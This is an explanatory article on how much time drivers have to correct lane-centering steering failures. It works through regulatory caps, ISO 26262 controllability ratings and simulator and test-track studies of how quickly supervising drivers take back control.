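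Buyers cannot tell from a car's grade how well it steered through the bend. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings*, a "Good" system has lane centering and adaptive cruise control that perform well in most situations, while an "Entry" system typically helps only in the less challenging ones. Assistance competence is the lower of two scores, one for how well the car assists and one for how well it keeps the driver engaged. A car that steers very well can therefore get a poor grade because its name or displays encourage the driver to stop watching. Safety backup includes collision avoidance and what the car does when a sensor is blocked or the driver stops responding. In the 2025 results, the Porsche Macan scored 85% for assistance competence and 92% for safety backup (Autonomous Vehicle International), while the MG ZS, graded "Moderate", scored 65% and 62% (Sagathevan, 2025).

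## How much time a driver has when the steering goes wrong

A driver has to correct a steering error before the car uses up the space beside it. The time this leaves is often about a second on a motorway, and it depends on the lane width, the speed, the bend and how the steering fails.

### When the steering support vanishes

Take a car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.6 m lane, with 0.9 m to spare on each side. It is going round a bend at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when lane centering stops and the front wheels straighten. The car carries on in a straight line while the lane curves away. In *t* seconds it travels *vt* metres, and over that distance a bend of radius *R* moves away from the straight line by about

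*y* = *v*²*t*²/(2*R*)

The car reaches the lane line when *y* equals the margin *d*, so

*t* = √(2*Rd*)/*v*

The distance to the line, √(2*Rd*), is the same at any speed. It is 40 m in a bend with a radius of 900 m and 27 m in one with a radius of 400 m. A faster car covers that distance in less time.

On a straight road, a car pointing exactly along its lane would stay in it for a while without steering. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s and points half a degree to one side, it drifts sideways at 30 × sin 0.5°, or 0.26 m/s.

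| Situation at 30 m/s | Time to the lane line (0.9 m) | Time to a car centred in the next lane (1.8 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Bend, radius 900 m | 1.3 s | 1.9 s |
| Bend, radius 400 m | 0.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Straight road, heading half a degree off | 3.4 s | 6.9 s |

The calculation assumes a constant speed and radius, a flat road, and a car that starts in the centre of its lane and, in the bends, parallel to it. It also assumes that the wheels straighten instantly. If they take half a second, the driver gains about a quarter of a second, and a hand resting on the steering wheel may slow the straightening further. The driver can also have less time, because cars with lane centering tend to run towards the outside of bends, as Wang and colleagues found. A car that starts 0.4 m off centre on that side reaches the line in 1.0 s in the gentler bend and 0.7 s in the sharper one.

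The driver also has to act before the car gets to the line, because by then it is moving sideways and needs room to stop doing so. Let *b* = *v*²/*R* be the sideways acceleration that the bend demands. Suppose the driver steers hard enough to follow the bend and, on top of that, to slow the outward drift at *a* = 2 m/s². The car stays in its lane only if this correction starts within

*t* = √(2*d*/(*b*(1 + *b*/*a*)))

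The driver has 1.1 s in the 900 m bend and 0.6 s in the 400 m bend. In the sharper bend, the driver needs a total lateral acceleration of 4.25 m/s², nearly half of what dry asphalt allows.

### When the car steers the wrong way

Lane centering can also steer actively towards the edge of the lane, for example because it is following a false line. Here the law limits how violent the error can be, at least while the system works as designed. For lane centering in cars, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) contains three caps:

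- The maker declares a maximum lateral acceleration for the system, which may not exceed 3 m/s².
- The lateral jerk, averaged over any half second, may not exceed 5 m/s³.
- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons at the wheel.

Fifty newtons is roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Applied at the rim of a steering wheel with a 19 cm radius, it produces a torque of 9.5 newton metres, about three times the limit Euro NCAP uses when it scores how easily a driver can override a lane departure prevention system. Most adults with one hand on the wheel can apply this force.

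At a constant sideways acceleration *a*, a car moves a distance *y* sideways in √(2*y*/*a*) seconds. At 3 m/s², it covers 1 m in 0.82 s if the full acceleration is present from the start. If the acceleration instead builds at 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 s to reach 3 m/s², by which time the car has moved 0.18 m and is drifting at 0.9 m/s. The remaining 0.82 m takes another 0.5 s, for a total of about 1.1 s.

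Taken literally, the jerk cap limits only the average over half a second, so the acceleration can change by 2.5 m/s² within that time, however abruptly. A system that jumped straight to 2.5 m/s², held it for half a second and then went to 3 m/s² would comply, and the car would move 1 m sideways in 0.88 s. No real steering system can make such a jump instantly, so the worst case lies between 0.88 and 1.1 s.

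The acceleration cap applies to the car, not to its movement relative to the lane. In a left-hand bend that demands 2.25 m/s² to the left, a car that wrongly accelerates at 3 m/s² to the right has an acceleration of 5.25 m/s² relative to the lane. The bend makes little difference to the time available, because the jerk cap gives most of the protection in the first second. With the acceleration changing at 5 m/s³, the car reaches the line in 1.03 s, compared with 1.06 s on a straight road.

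Caps on force or acceleration don't help a driver whose car steers too little, and the United Nations rules are lenient about this. Between 100 and 130 km/h, a maker may declare a maximum lateral acceleration as low as 0.8 m/s². The 900 m bend requires 1.0 m/s² at 108 km/h, so a car can comply and still be unable to hold a fairly ordinary motorway bend. It would drift out slowly, taking about 3 s to reach the line. If the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross the line, the system has to keep assisting and give a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, but by then the car has already drifted the 0.9 m to the line. If the system itself fails, the 2018 text requires only a visual signal, which a driver watching the road may well miss.

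### openpilot's rule

*Safety*, a page of comma.ai's openpilot documentation, sets two design requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by braking or pressing the cancel button, and the car "must not alter its trajectory too quickly for the driver to safely react". Using limits from two ISO standards, comma.ai calculates that the car needs 0.9 s to move 1 m sideways at maximum actuation, which is close to the 0.88 s that a literal reading of the United Nations caps allows.

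An older comma.ai blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains how the software enforces the rule. The limits are enforced in the panda, a small device that relays messages between openpilot and the car. The neural network that chooses the path runs elsewhere, so the panda should block any command that exceeds the limits, however wrong the network is. This is sensible because nobody can prove that a neural network will never command a swerve, but it is easy to check whether a command exceeds a numerical limit.

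By the bend calculation, if openpilot does nothing in a 400 m bend at 108 km/h, the car reaches the line in 0.9 s, about as fast as in the worst swerve the limits permit. This contradicts the same post's claim to developers that at Level 2 "doing nothing is always a safe option". Doing nothing is safe only if the driver is already steering or can start within roughly half a second. The post makes constant attention its first principle, and *Safety* describes an alert driver as necessary but not sufficient. However, the rule only limits how fast openpilot can steer the car away from the lane. It doesn't cover how fast the car leaves the lane when the road bends and openpilot fails to steer.

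### How engineers rate the driver's chances

Carmakers use ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, to assess whether a driver could cope with a fault. Engineers following the standard rate every hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt, exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability (C0 to C3) is how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm.

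| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the 90% figure from an annex to the standard. The three ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, which determines how rigorously the maker must guard against the fault. A hazard below A needs only ordinary quality management. On a motorway, severity and exposure are usually both rated at the maximum, because people can die and cars spend so much time there. Controllability then determines the level, with C1 giving ASIL B, C2 giving ASIL C, and C3 giving ASIL D.

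A lot therefore depends on the share of drivers who can cope, which is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can cope, a maker would have to test 29 randomly chosen drivers without a single failure. To show it for 99% of drivers, the maker would have to test 299. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising over ASILs*, complain that the standard gives little help with building such evidence. They are engineers at Protean Electric, which makes in-wheel electric motors, and they had to work out what happens when one of these motors suddenly pulls the car to one side.

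According to Ellims and Monkhouse, how quickly a driver can correct a steering fault depends on whether the driver reacts by reflex or has to think. They cite experiments in which drivers countered a sudden, unwanted turn of the car within 180 to 220 milliseconds. In 89 trial runs with their own test car, reaction times were generally consistent with a reflex of under half a second. A driver who has no ready-made response and must work out what is wrong can take a second or more to act effectively, which they consider too long in many scenarios. Their company had an interest in finding such faults controllable. Their test drivers were also steering for themselves, so the results are better evidence about manual driving than about supervising an assistance system.

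The reflex also depends on the driver feeling a change in the car's motion. When the steering cuts out in the 400 m bend, the car's rate of turn falls from 4.3 degrees per second to zero, which an attentive driver should feel at once. With a half-degree heading error on a straight road, the rate of turn doesn't change at all. The driver has 3.4 s but can detect the drift only by sight, so a driver who looks away for those seconds gets no cue.

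Ellims and Monkhouse report a study of wind gusts in which drivers could handle sudden turns of up to about 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h. At that speed, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² corresponds to a turn of 4.1 degrees per second. The jerk cap makes the turn build up more gradually, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the acceleration cap alone does not keep a steering error within the range that drivers handled in that study.

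### The NHTSA/Volpe hazard study

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), Becker, Yount and colleagues published the most detailed public application of ISO 26262 to lane centering. They worked at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They listed 24 functions of a generic system and considered what would happen if each were missing, too strong, too weak, intermittent, reversed, stuck or active at the wrong time. This gave 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. For example, a controller might calculate the right amount of torque but in the wrong direction.

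This method and a second one produced a list of five hazards. Becker and colleagues rated each hazard twice for Level 2, once for a system that ensures the driver stays engaged and once for a system that does not.

| Hazard | Driver engaged | Driver may not be engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
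| Unexpected loss of lane centering | B | D |
| Badly coordinated handover between driver and system | B | D |
| Interference with other systems, such as stability control | B | D |

The two columns differ only in what the driver is doing. If the design cannot ensure that the driver is watching, every hazard needs the strictest level, as in a car with no driver. The researchers added the right-hand column after reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems, and because response times in the studies they cite range from 0.7 s after a lane departure warning to around 10 s for attention to return to the road. In a companion report, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) also treat driver disengagement as a foreseeable misuse that designers have to plan for.

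NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018) explains the B ratings. For an engaged driver, it rates too little steering and a sudden loss of steering as C1 at most at every speed, meaning that at least 99% of drivers would usually avoid harm. It rates too much steering as C3 at all speeds above 40 km/h.

These ratings look too optimistic about lost steering. The analysts varied speed, type of road, the presence of pedestrians and whether the driver was already manoeuvring, but not the radius of the bend. A loss of steering on a straight interstate therefore gets the same C1 rating as one in a bend of 400 m radius, though the driver has several seconds on the straight and only 0.6 s in the bend. Becker and colleagues note that the speed of the departure depends heavily on the road's geometry, but their rating does not account for it.

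The C3 rating for excessive steering assumes that nothing limits the torque. With the United Nations caps in place, a car that wrongly steers on a straight road reaches the lane line in about 1.06 s, slightly longer than after a loss of steering in the sharp bend. A manufacturer that relies on a cap to keep excessive steering controllable must therefore make sure the cap itself does not fail, and a cap in the same software as the fault offers little protection.

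The study turns its findings into 47 illustrative, non-binding functional safety requirements. One is to limit the system's strength so that it doesn't significantly hinder a driver who takes over. Becker and colleagues give 3 newton metres as an example. Another is that the maker should validate, for each intended use, that the driver has enough time to resume steering if lane centering fails without warning. The study doesn't specify the number of seconds, but the calculations above show that it would have to differ between a straight road and a tight bend.

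ISO 26262 covers faults, so this analysis does not include cases where the camera works perfectly but the car follows a tar seam instead of a lane marking. The driver then has no more time to respond than if the controller had broken.

### Koopman's condition

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that supervising a Level 2 system is safe only if every intervention that safety requires leaves the driver enough time to notice the problem and start to act. The argument applies to design limits as well as faults. Perception-response time, as Koopman uses the term, runs from the moment a problem becomes perceptible to the moment the person starts to act. It is never zero, varies between people, and can stretch to tens of seconds in complicated situations.

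The condition is hard to meet because good automation lengthens the driver's response time. Koopman imagines a car that stops at 999 stop signs in a row and drives through the next one. Hardly any driver would have a foot ready to brake by then, though they would if the car had missed half the signs. Similarly, a driver whose car drifts wide in bends every few kilometres stays alert, but one whose car has held its lane perfectly for a year has learned that bends need no attention.

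Koopman concludes that a sudden swerve too fast for an ordinary driver to correct is a design defect, and that nobody should blame the driver for it. The maker cannot make the driver responsible for such an error by describing it in the manual. Koopman wants the car to enforce limits that are a matter of degree, such as how worn a lane line may be, because drivers cannot judge when the paint is too faint for a camera.

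It may be too strict to require that a driver have time to correct every steering failure. A burst tyre can also leave the driver of an ordinary car no time, and we do not call all cars defective. Under ISO 26262, an uncontrollable fault is acceptable if the maker has made it sufficiently unlikely. That reasoning is fair for broken hardware but much weaker for worn markings and sharp bends, which lane centering meets all the time and which reliable electronics will not make rare.

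Koopman also does not specify a number of seconds or a share of drivers. "Ordinary driver" could mean the median driver or the slowest tenth, and the same system could pass or fail depending on which is meant.

### Which drivers have enough time

We can still test the condition by choosing some response times and calculating how far the car moves sideways. In the table below, the swerve's sideways acceleration builds at 5 m/s³ to the cap of 3 m/s² and continues until the driver overrides it. The driver starts to correct after 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds, then slows the sideways drift at 2 m/s², as before. The last column gives the latest time the driver can start correcting and still keep the car in its lane.

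| Error at 30 m/s | Response after 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 2 s | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading half a degree off, straight road | 0.15 m | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 3.4 s |
| Steering lost, 900 m bend | 0.2 m | 0.75 m | 3.0 m | 1.1 s |
| Steering lost, 400 m bend | 0.6 m | 2.4 m | 9.6 m | 0.6 s |
| Capped swerve, straight road | 0.2 m | 1.9 m | 10.9 m | 0.8 s |

The lane line is at 0.9 m, and a car centred in the next lane is at 1.8 m.

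The caps work as intended for a driver who is watching the road with both hands on the wheel, feels the error and reacts by reflex. This driver keeps the car in its lane in all four cases, though with only a tenth of a second to spare in the 400 m bend.

One second is a reasonable guess for the response time of a driver who is watching but has to reach for the wheel or needs a moment to realise what is happening. This driver can cope with the slow drift and, just about, the gentler bend. In the sharper bend and the swerve, the car goes far enough to hit a vehicle alongside. The caps do not meet Koopman's condition here, even though the driver has followed the manual fully.

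A driver reading a message can easily take two seconds to react, and with that delay only the slow drift is harmless. Protecting this driver from a swerve would require a much lower cap on lateral acceleration. With the same correction, the cap would have to be about 0.38 m/s², roughly an eighth of its present value, to keep the car within 0.9 m. At 108 km/h, a system that weak would hardly steer, since it could hold only bends with a radius of more than about 2,400 m.

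### Buying more time

Tighter caps soon make the system useless, so the easiest remaining way to give the driver more time is to slow the car. If it slows from 108 to 72 km/h for the 400 m bend, the driver has 1.1 s to start correcting a loss of steering, instead of 0.6 s.

Redundancy can give the driver much more time. Becker and colleagues distinguish systems that switch off after a fault from "fail-operational" ones, which have enough spare controllers, sensors and power supplies to keep steering after any single electronic fault. A fail-operational system could hold the lane until the driver is ready, possibly for minutes. They also describe a compromise in which the steering hardware has a backup and the car follows a path it worked out before the fault, long enough for the driver to take over. They consider a system without any such backup generally suitable when the driver is engaged,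 but want detailed analysis before anyone relies on it when the driver may not be.

Adding cameras of the same type does not help if the error lies in what the camera sees. Three identical cameras may well all identify the same tar seam as a lane line. The reading from a different type of sensor, such as a lidar, might differ from theirs, and the car could then warn the driver before it starts to follow the seam.

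## Simulator and test-track experiments on taking back the steering

The response times used above, of half a second, one second and two seconds, were assumptions. Researchers have measured actual response times by asking volunteers to supervise a self-steering car, in a simulator or on a test track, and then making the steering fail or leading the car to something it cannot handle.

Four experiments provide most of the evidence. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) and *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019) tested how drivers responded when the steering failed without warning. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as using a touchscreen.) *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023)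 tested drivers on a bend too tight for the system. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested them with an obstacle in the lane.

| | Volunteers and apparatus | Automated driving before the event | What went wrong | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | 20 university staff and students, fixed simulator | 5 to 9 seconds, in 192 short trials each | Steering error in an 80 m bend at 29 km/h | None |
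| Louw and colleagues | 30 regular drivers, moving simulator | Usually 1 to 3 minutes between failures, 12 failures each | System switched off on straights and in 1,000 m bends at 113 km/h | Only a changed symbol on the dashboard |
| Paula and colleagues | 32 drivers, moving simulator | 8.7 km | System reached its steering limit in a 190 m bend | Message and sound 0.35 s after crossing the centre line |
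| Victor and colleagues | 106 Volvo employees, real car on a test track | 30 minutes | Obstacle in the lane; for 16 drivers, also a drift into the next lane | None |

### Silent failures in bends

Mole and colleagues tested how a driver's response depends on the urgency of the failure. They graded each failure by how long the car would take to reach the edge of the lane if the driver did nothing, from 2.2 s to almost 20 s. The volunteers rested their hands loosely on the wheel, watched the road, and pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. In half the trials, they also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters, which occupied their minds but left their eyes free.

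They nearly always succeeded. The car left the road in only nine trials, or 0.25% of the total. But the delay before they took over was far from constant. In the model that Mole and colleagues fitted to trials without the letter task, the average works out at

response time ≈ 0.64 × (time to the lane edge) − 0.33 s

A driver with 2.2 s available takes over after about 1.1 s, and one with 4.7 s after about 2.7 s. A gentler failure leaves a larger margin, but drivers use up nearly two-thirds of the extra time before they react. One explanation is that people respond once they have seen enough evidence of an error, which takes longer when the car drifts slowly.

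The letter task reduced drivers' remaining margin by about a tenth of a second and made their first steering correction about 12% smaller than in equally urgent situations without the task. Differences between trials by the same person accounted for 61% of the variation in response, and differences between people accounted for 35%. A driver who reacts in time on one occasion may therefore be slow on another, and keeping the slowest people away from these systems would remove only a minor part of the risk.

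The team then used the model to predict what would happen if a car stopped steering in a bend on an ordinary road. If the driver has 2 s to correct the steering before the car leaves its lane, the model predicts a lane departure in 1.3% of failures, or 4.4% if the driver is also doing the letter task. In typical British bends, the car would leave its lane after about 1.6 s on a rural road at 60 mph and 2.7 s on a motorway at 70 mph. If surprise adds a second to the driver's response time, the model predicts lane departures in more than 75% of failures in these bends.

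That last figure is the most relevant to real driving, because the volunteers met a steering error in every 15-second trial and could hardly have been surprised. It is also the least certain, because the extra second comes from research on warned takeovers. The rural prediction also goes beyond the data, since nobody in the experiment had less than 2.2 s to respond to a failure. The model also treats the car as a single point, but in the rural bend the wheels of a car 1.8 m wide would reach the line after about 1.1 s, not 1.6 s.

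Louw and colleagues used a motorway and longer drives. Drivers kept their hands off the wheel and read aloud the words on roadside signs, which gave them a reason to watch the road. In one of the two drives, they also had to find and touch upward-pointing arrows on a screen in the centre console. At each failure, the assistance switched off and the steering wheel angle shifted by 0.2 degrees, a cue the researchers chose because it was hard to notice.

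Drivers eventually took back the steering after all 360 failures. But in 50 of the 356 cases with usable data, the centre of the car left its lane before the driver switched the automation back on.

| | Average time to take over | Lane excursions |
|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 1.5 s | 15 |
| Signs and arrows | 2.2 s | 35 |
| Bends | 1.5 s | 32 |
| Straights | 2.4 s | 18 |

(The paper prints the first two averages the wrong way round, but its text and conclusions make clear that the arrow task slowed people down.)

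Drivers reacted faster in bends than on straights but still left the lane more often, because a bend requires more correction and leaves less time for it. A short response time is therefore weak evidence of safety unless we also know how quickly the car was leaving its lane. The 15 excursions in the drive without arrows, about 8% of the failures in that drive, are perhaps more worrying, because in the ten seconds before a failure these drivers directed about three-quarters of their fixations at the road ahead.

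### A bend the system cannot hold

Paula and colleagues studied a limit of the system rather than a fault. They first drove cars with VW Travel Assist and Tesla Autopilot along a winding country road and recorded how a car can cross the centre line in a tight bend. The cause was the United Nations cap of 3 m/s² on lateral acceleration. Within this cap, a car can follow a flat bend with a radius of 190 m only up to about 86 km/h. The team then programmed the simulator to reproduce this behaviour with an oncoming car in the other lane.

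One of the 32 volunteers had little confidence in the system and steered through the bend manually. The other 31 let the car steer, and all ended up in the oncoming lane. Twenty-nine of these 31 had their hands on or between their knees, which the system allowed for 15 s at a time.

The volunteers' hands began to move, on average, 0.37 s after the front tyre touched the centre line. They began steering 0.44 s later and took another 0.65 s to reach the largest steering angle. The cars spent 1.9 s in the oncoming lane and travelled about 40 m in it. Volunteers with experience of driver assistance did no better than the others.

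The data from Paula and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that drivers could not avoid leaving the lane. The team started timing when the car reached the lane line, because the volunteers said they had realised they must act when the car was close to the line or about to cross it. A driver who noticed a little earlier that the car was running wide would have had time to correct it. None of the 31 volunteers acted on that earlier sign, although nothing was distracting them. Once they knew something was wrong, they began steering in about 0.8 s, and they spent more than half of that time bringing their hands to the wheel.

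### Supervising compared with steering by hand

None of these four experiments gave the same emergency to people steering for themselves, so they cannot show how much of the delay comes from automation. Shen (2016) made this comparison in *Quantifying Drivers' Responses to Failures of Semi-autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a Clemson University dissertation. Drivers who used lane keeping and adaptive cruise control together responded worse when the lane keeping failed than those who drove manually or used lane keeping alone.

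Shen published one such experiment in 2017 with Neyens, who supervised the dissertation. Canadian Underwriter reported that 48 people drove a simulator with or without automation, and with or without a film to watch. According to Davey (2017), those with automation did worse on reaction time, how long they stayed out of their lane and how far they turned the wheel. The film worsened their response further.

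Paula and colleagues give figures from another account of Shen's work, in which a sudden crosswind pushed the car out of its lane on a straight road. Supervising drivers took 1.27 s on average to start steering, compared with 0.69 s for those driving manually. The standard deviation doubled, from 0.30 to 0.61 s. This wider spread matters at least as much as the average, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to leave the lane. Supervising drivers who also had a non-driving task took up to 0.3 s longer.

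### Watching an obstacle and driving into it

In the experiments by Victor and colleagues, the steering worked almost perfectly, but drivers had to avoid an obstacle on the road. The volunteers followed another car round a test track near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the volunteer about 3 s, or 60 m, to avoid it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible about 11 s before the volunteer's car reached it, as the road passed over a crest.

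The researchers gave the first 30 drivers little guidance, telling them only that they would ride in a self-driving car, that they should supervise it, and that they should keep their hands off the wheel. For this group only, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six drivers steered, only one of them before the brakes came on. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than 8 s at some point during the half hour, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

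The next 16 drivers read a two-page manual that explained the car's limits and their duty to supervise it, and they received a reminder if they looked away too long. The car also no longer braked for the obstacle. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane and, if the driver did nothing, returned by itself after 8 to 18 s. Six drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

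The last 60 drivers had the most preparation. They took a half-hour class, usually one day to two weeks beforehand, that showed videos of a car leaving the road and of an obstacle that the system would not detect. Half also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and received a reminder if they let go for more than 5 s. Sixteen of the 60 crashed.

| Preparation | Hands-on rule | Obstacle | Crashed |
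|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | No | Dummy car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Yes | Dummy car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers who had to act for themselves crashed (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%). The five groups are far too small to rank, so the class may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem.

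Most of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle or had realised too late that it would not. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. One said they had been about to steer but held back because they were sure the car would go round the bag. Several said they trusted the car so much because it had kept its lane and its distance well, although it had not been designed to handle such an obstacle.

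The 28% needs careful interpretation. Nobody drove manually into the same situation, so we do not know how many attentive drivers would have hit a rubbish bag that appeared 3 s ahead. The obstacles were also soft. Some drivers said that hitting one in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous, and two of the first five who crashed had decided not to intervene. Drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who had just crashed may have reported high trust partly to explain the crash.

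### Whether hands on the wheel help

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos of the same 76 drivers to time each step of the response. Among those who had taken the class, drivers with the hands-on rule started to steer a median of 1.31 s before reaching the obstacle, and drivers without it 1.58 s before. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Nine of 30 drivers with the rule crashed, as did seven of 30 without it.

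The rule evidently did not reduce crashes dramatically, but the comparison is too small to rule out a useful reduction. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 16 percentage points lower to 29 points higher.

The kind of emergency also matters. A driver holding the wheel feels nothing unusual when the car drives steadily towards a rubbish bag, so they still have to see the bag and decide to steer. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that a driver holding the wheel might counter-steer by reflex if the steering itself makes an abrupt error. They also cite an experiment on lane drift in which requiring hands on the wheel helped when it followed visual alerts that drivers had ignored. Paula and colleagues' volunteers spent 0.44 s moving their hands, and a driver already holding the wheel would save most of that time. Holding the wheel therefore helps drivers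 respond faster once they have decided to act, but there is little evidence that it makes them decide sooner.

### Why drivers respond late

The simplest explanation is that the driver is looking elsewhere. Louw and colleagues' drivers directed only 34% of their fixations at the road in the ten seconds before a failure when they were doing the arrow task, and they took about 0.7 s longer to respond. Even among drivers who had been watching the road, the share of fixations on the dashboard display and steering wheel area rose from 19% to 33% in the first two seconds after a failure. As the car drifted, they were probably checking whether the automation was still on.

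Inattention explains less of what happened on the Gothenburg test track, where all but one of the drivers were looking at the road throughout the last two seconds before reaching the obstacle. Of those who crashed, a third never put their hands on the wheel, and nearly half never started to steer.

Pipkorn and colleagues explain this through predictive processing, a theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson, 2018) applies to driving. On this account, the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and tries to reduce any mismatch. For someone driving manually, an obstacle that grows rapidly in view creates a mismatch that prompts action. A driver who expects the car to brake or steer can watch the same obstacle grow for longer before anything seems wrong.

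The timing fits this account, as drivers with high trust started to steer 1.10 s before the obstacle and those with low trust 1.91 s before. All 21 drivers who crashed had high trust, but so did 25 who avoided the obstacle, so expectation cannot be the whole explanation. An earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of those who crashed had given the road little visual attention during the preceding half hour. They were looking at the obstacle by the end, but they may not have been following the road well enough to understand quickly what it meant. Inattention and misplaced expectation probably reinforce each other, and these experiments cannot fully separate their effects.

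Trust may also stop people from correcting a car that steers when it should not. *Do you trust me?*, a study of automated evasive manoeuvres, found that after a couple of hours on public roads most participants let the car swerve for a hazard that had suddenly appeared. The car was right to swerve, but drivers who have learned to accept sudden steering might be equally passive if it swerved because of a false lane line. The study did not test this. According to Universität der Bundeswehr München, the German projects Aktiv-IQF and UR:BAN also ran tests on the design of collision avoidance systems, a problem closer to overriding the car than to noticing that it has stopped steering.

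Some drivers take over in time and then steer badly. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, all nine departures from the road happened after the driver had already taken control. Manual drivers look where they want to go, and their hands follow. According to the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation breaks this link because the driver's gaze no longer guides the steering. The study cites work by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers. When they took over to avoid an obstacle, they swung further to the side and came closer to a collision. A driver who steered by hand an hour ago needs a moment to get the feel of the car again, but has not forgotten how to steer, unlike Bainbridge's operators, whose skills had faded over months.

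### Why warned takeovers are a poor guide

Far more research exists on takeovers that begin with a warning. TU Dresden (2022) reports that less than 10% of published papers deal with system failures caused by an error, and identifies a particular gap in research on takeovers without a prompt. Filling this gap with results from warned takeovers is risky because the times can differ. In a review of warned and other takeovers by Zhang and colleagues, which Louw and colleagues cite, drivers took 2.54 s on average without another task and 3.12 s with one that occupied their eyes and hands. Louw and colleagues' drivers needed only 1.5 s and 2.2 s after silent failures.

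Louw and colleagues had told their drivers that failures would occur, while researchers who study warned takeovers often give the driver more time, and people with more time tend to use it. The results therefore don't show that a warning slows people down. The length of a warned takeover depends partly on how much time the car allows, so it cannot be subtracted from the second or so that a driver has in a bend.

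A warning also gets the attention of a driver who is looking down at a phone and makes clear that the driver must act now. After a silent failure, the driver has to work this out from the car's movement. In Shen's experiments, an audible alert 1.48 s before the predicted lane departure helped supervising drivers respond, although its effect on manual drivers was mixed.

Some drivers never respond to a silent failure, so an average response time excludes them. The six drivers who let their car wander into the next lane and back have no response time. If the other ten had all reacted within a second, their average would look reassuring, even though more than a third of the group had failed to act.

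Silent failures also vary in how easy they are to anticipate. Hopkins (2019), in the University of Toronto thesis *Human Automation Coordination*, distinguishes failures with a cue outside the car from those without one. A driver who knows that worn lane markings can make the system fail can get ready when approaching them, but an electronic fault on a well-marked road gives no such cue. Mole and colleagues' volunteers had no visible reason to expect an error at one point in a bend rather than another, so their results are of little use for judging how much drivers gain from reading the road ahead.

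### What volunteers and simulators leave uncertain

Volunteers react faster when they know that something will go wrong. Louw and colleagues' drivers took an average of 2.2 s to react to the first failure in a series, 1.7 s to the second and 1.6 s to the third. Even the first was not a complete surprise, because the written instructions had said that the automation would fail. An owner whose car has steered well for months gets no such warning, so 1.5 s is probably a good reaction time for that driver rather than a typical one.

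Real danger might have the opposite effect. Louw and colleagues point out that it could make drivers more alert and responsive than a simulated threat does. On the test track, Volvo's volunteers had a safety driver in the back seat, and the only other traffic was the robot-controlled car in front. A driver who knows this may be content to wait and see what the car does. The researchers cannot easily make the danger more convincing without putting volunteers at real risk.

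The experimental setup can affect the results. Mole and colleagues' simulator did not move or make vehicle sounds, so drivers lacked cues that help them feel a change in the car's path. This may have slowed the volunteers' responses, while constant practice and the lack of traffic sped them up. Mole and colleagues expect the second effect to be larger and treat their predicted lane departures as a best case. This is reasonable, but they did not measure the two effects separately. In other studies, a hidden person plays the part of the automation. *Do you trust me?* concedes that its experimenter may not have copied an automated system completely, so participants may have been supervising something slightly different from a commercial system.

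Driving for half an hour with a flawless system also differs from owning a car with lane centering, because owners build up habits over months and encounter more mistakes. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would steer more often and trust the car less if it kept its lane less precisely, which fits Koopman's point that frequent errors keep drivers alert. The results of these experiments therefore apply best to systems that hardly ever fail, and less to lane centering that drivers often have to correct.

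The choice of volunteers also limits these experiments. Mole and colleagues tested 20 people aged 20 to 32, three of whom had no British driving licence. Paula and colleagues chose people aged 24 to 46 because drivers over 55 react more slowly. Volvo's volunteers included people in their sixties, but all were employees, who may have had unusual confidence in the company's cars. Louw and colleagues tested a wider range of ages but only 30 drivers, too few to show how the slowest older drivers cope with a bend that leaves them about a second to respond.

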